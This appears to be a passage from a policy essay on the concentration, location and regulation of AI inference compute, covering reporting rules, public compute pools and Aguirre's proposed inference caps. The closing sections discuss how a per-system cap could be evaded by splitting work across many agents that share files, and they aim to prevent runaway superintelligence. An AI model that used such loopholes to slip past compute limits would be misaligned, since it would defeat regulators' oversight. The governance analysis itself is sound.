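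Inference scaling also lets people buy better answers. A user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a hard math problem and nothing extra on an easy one. When Ord wrote, OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version of its service that used the most inference. He contrasts this with Andy Warhol's remark that the president and a poor man drink the same Coca-Cola.

OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that AI could compound the advantages of established institutions if only the largest can afford the most capable agents. Cheaper models help people who need an answer of a fixed quality, such as a correct tax return, but they help much less in a lawsuit or a financial market, where the result depends on having better advice than the other side.

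### Who holds the capacity

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate covers compute for both training and inference, and Epoch's data leave out some owners.

Owners don't always decide what the chips do, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that these two developers used 15 to 20 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025 and illustrates how quickly that could change. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third annually:

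share after five years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84%

Epoch rounds this to 80 percent and calls the illustration naive. The two companies can grow faster than the industry only while other users still hold a large share of the compute. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry quadrupled its compute too, which would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year.

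Newer figures are consistent with the early part of the illustration. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Because chips are also getting cheaper, the two companies' computing capacity may be growing faster than their spending.

The concentration of AI compute makes oversight easier, since a regulator could learn about most of the world's supply from a handful of companies. It also means a few executives can decide whether millions of copies of AI models are used for customers, governments or their companies' own projects.

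### Where the chips are

The location of chips matters to governments because they have jurisdiction over chips in their territory, and nearby chips also respond faster. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps where large cloud companies offer AI chips. It divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips suitable for training, a "Compute South" with chips better suited to inference, and "Compute Deserts" with no public cloud AI chips.

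The same researchers published a larger count in 2025, covering nine cloud providers. They found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips for training and nine had only chips for inference. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that US companies ran 87 of the AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

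The nine inference-only countries probably have little inference capacity. The OECD now collects similar data automatically and sorts chips into tiers. Its *AI compute* places chips such as Nvidia's T4 and Amazon's Inferentia in the inference-only tier, and the H100, H200 and Blackwell chips in the training tier. The training chips also run large models best, so a country in the Compute South has weaker chips rather than chips that specialise in serving models.

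Neither count measures how many chips each place has. The OECD classifies a location with one H100 the same way as a location with 100,000. The maps also leave out private clusters, so a country can have a large AI data centre and still appear on them as a compute desert.

Data on electrical capacity give a better idea of scale, though they cover all kinds of computing. The World Bank found that in June 2025, high-income countries had 77 percent of the capacity in co-location data centres, which rent space to many companies, while low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent.

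Having chips within its borders does not give a country full control of them. Hawkins and colleagues, as summarised by Ansari, distinguish three levels at which a country can have influence: the territory where the chips are, the nationality of the cloud company and the nationality of the chip's designer. If a data centre in Kenya ran on Nvidia chips owned by Microsoft, the United States would have influence at two of the three levels. US and Chinese laws can also require companies to hand over data they store abroad.

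Some providers already let customers keep their inference in a particular place. Anthropic, for example, lets them limit it to the United States or leave it unrestricted. This helps customers in countries where the provider has chips, but it can't create capacity elsewhere.

### Reporting capacity

The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had data on its national AI compute. The website for physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for standardised tracking and verification of AI computing power. The essay argues that AI systems are inherently unpredictable because they learn how to achieve goals instead of following precise instructions.

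A single figure for total capacity would be easy to misread. A million H100-equivalents could run 30 million short conversations or fewer than 2 million long tasks, and a cluster used for training today could serve customers next week. But a regulator that wants to know how much AI work a company could do needs to know its potential capacity, regardless of how it is using its chips now. Owners could confidentially report how many of each type of chip they have, which would let the regulator calculate memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed. Reports from five companies would cover most of the world's supply.

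Keep the Future Human also describes a far more ambitious count, which would add up every computation that could have affected a model's output, including inference, training and preparing data. If another model produced some of the data, that model's computing would count too, back to the point where a person made a significant change. This would close the gap in the EU's rules, which leave the teacher's training out of a distilled model's total. But it would be nearly impossible to audit for an agent that reads web pages, because nobody knows how much computing went into each page.

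### Reporting internal use

Because the EU's duties depend on a model reaching the EU market, a company could run a powerful model internally without outsiders learning what it can do. Ord therefore wants to require companies to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans to improve them.

Looking only at capabilities would leave out the scale of the work. By the estimates above, 10,000 H100s could run up to 300,000 short-context copies, or 20,000 with 100,000 tokens of text each. Even the lower number is twice Epoch's rough count of the people who work at a frontier developer. A rule could require a company to report when it devotes 10,000 H100s' worth of computing to its own research agents.

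Companies have good reason to object, because the reports would reveal how they do research, which competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know. It is also unclear what counts as internal deployment, since a researcher who asks a model to fix some code is using it internally too. A threshold in chip-hours mostly avoids the second problem by counting all internal use together. OpenAI already tracks how much its researchers use coding agents.

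Confidential reports would reduce the risk of leaks, but they would only partly address Ord's concern, because only a regulator would read them. He worries that the public and most policymakers won't know what the best systems can do until a company releases them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short summary of capabilities and keep the details of scale confidential.

### Public compute

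Governments could also provide inference capacity themselves, so that access doesn't depend entirely on a few foreign companies. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their compute. The pool would be deliberately small, intended as a fallback that lets countries leave a supplier if they need to. A country with no fallback has little power to enforce its rules on a company that supplies all its AI.

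Cost is the main difficulty. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The political geography of AI infrastructure* observes that governments struggle to finance viable alternatives to the large cloud companies. The World Bank says that countries can easily buy computing from abroad, and that the United States supplies an estimated 87 percent of the world's cloud exports. A poor country might get more for its money by renting computing capacity than by building it.

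But a group of countries could afford a small pool. Renting 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would cost about $175 million a year. The pool would keep hospitals, courts and tax offices supplied with AI during a dispute, though it could not replace commercial services for a whole population. It would protect its members if a cloud company cut them off, but not from export controls, because it would still rely on foreign chips.

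Brookings (2026) prefers "managed interdependence", in which countries would work out whom they depend on, use several suppliers and require technical standards that make it easy to switch. This costs less than building data centres and would deal with the failure of one supplier. It is less useful if several suppliers from the same country withdraw together, which is what a public pool is meant to cover.

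### Caps on inference

In his essay Keep the Future Human, Aguirre goes further than reporting and proposes a hard cap on the computing that goes into a neural network and a limit on how fast an AI system can perform inference. He counts connected networks and other software as one system, so that a developer could not escape the limit by linking several models. He aims to prevent runaway superintelligence, but accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might still be possible.

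A fixed limit would become weaker every year. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit were 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. About 3,400 H100s could reach it, and they could run 100,000 copies of the model in the earlier example. If better models and software multiply the number of copies by 3 to 7 a year, the same limit would allow about 4 million to 30 million copies of equal quality after three years. Aguirre responds to doubts about enforcement by arguing that computing power is much easier to control than software. That would also help regulators lower the limit on a schedule and check that companies complied. But they would have to predict progress in software to set the schedule, and each reduction would affect products that people already used.

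A limit on each system would not cap a company's total capacity, and its effect would depend heavily on how a system is defined. If all the copies that a chatbot company runs counted as one system, a limit of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would shut down most of the popular services, even though their users' conversations are unrelated. If each conversation counted as a separate system, the company could run millions of research agents and let them share results through ordinary files. Aguirre's definition, which depends on whether the parts are connected, is the right one for the danger he has in mind. But to enforce it, inspectors would need to know which copies exchange information, and they can't learn that from chip counts or power readings.
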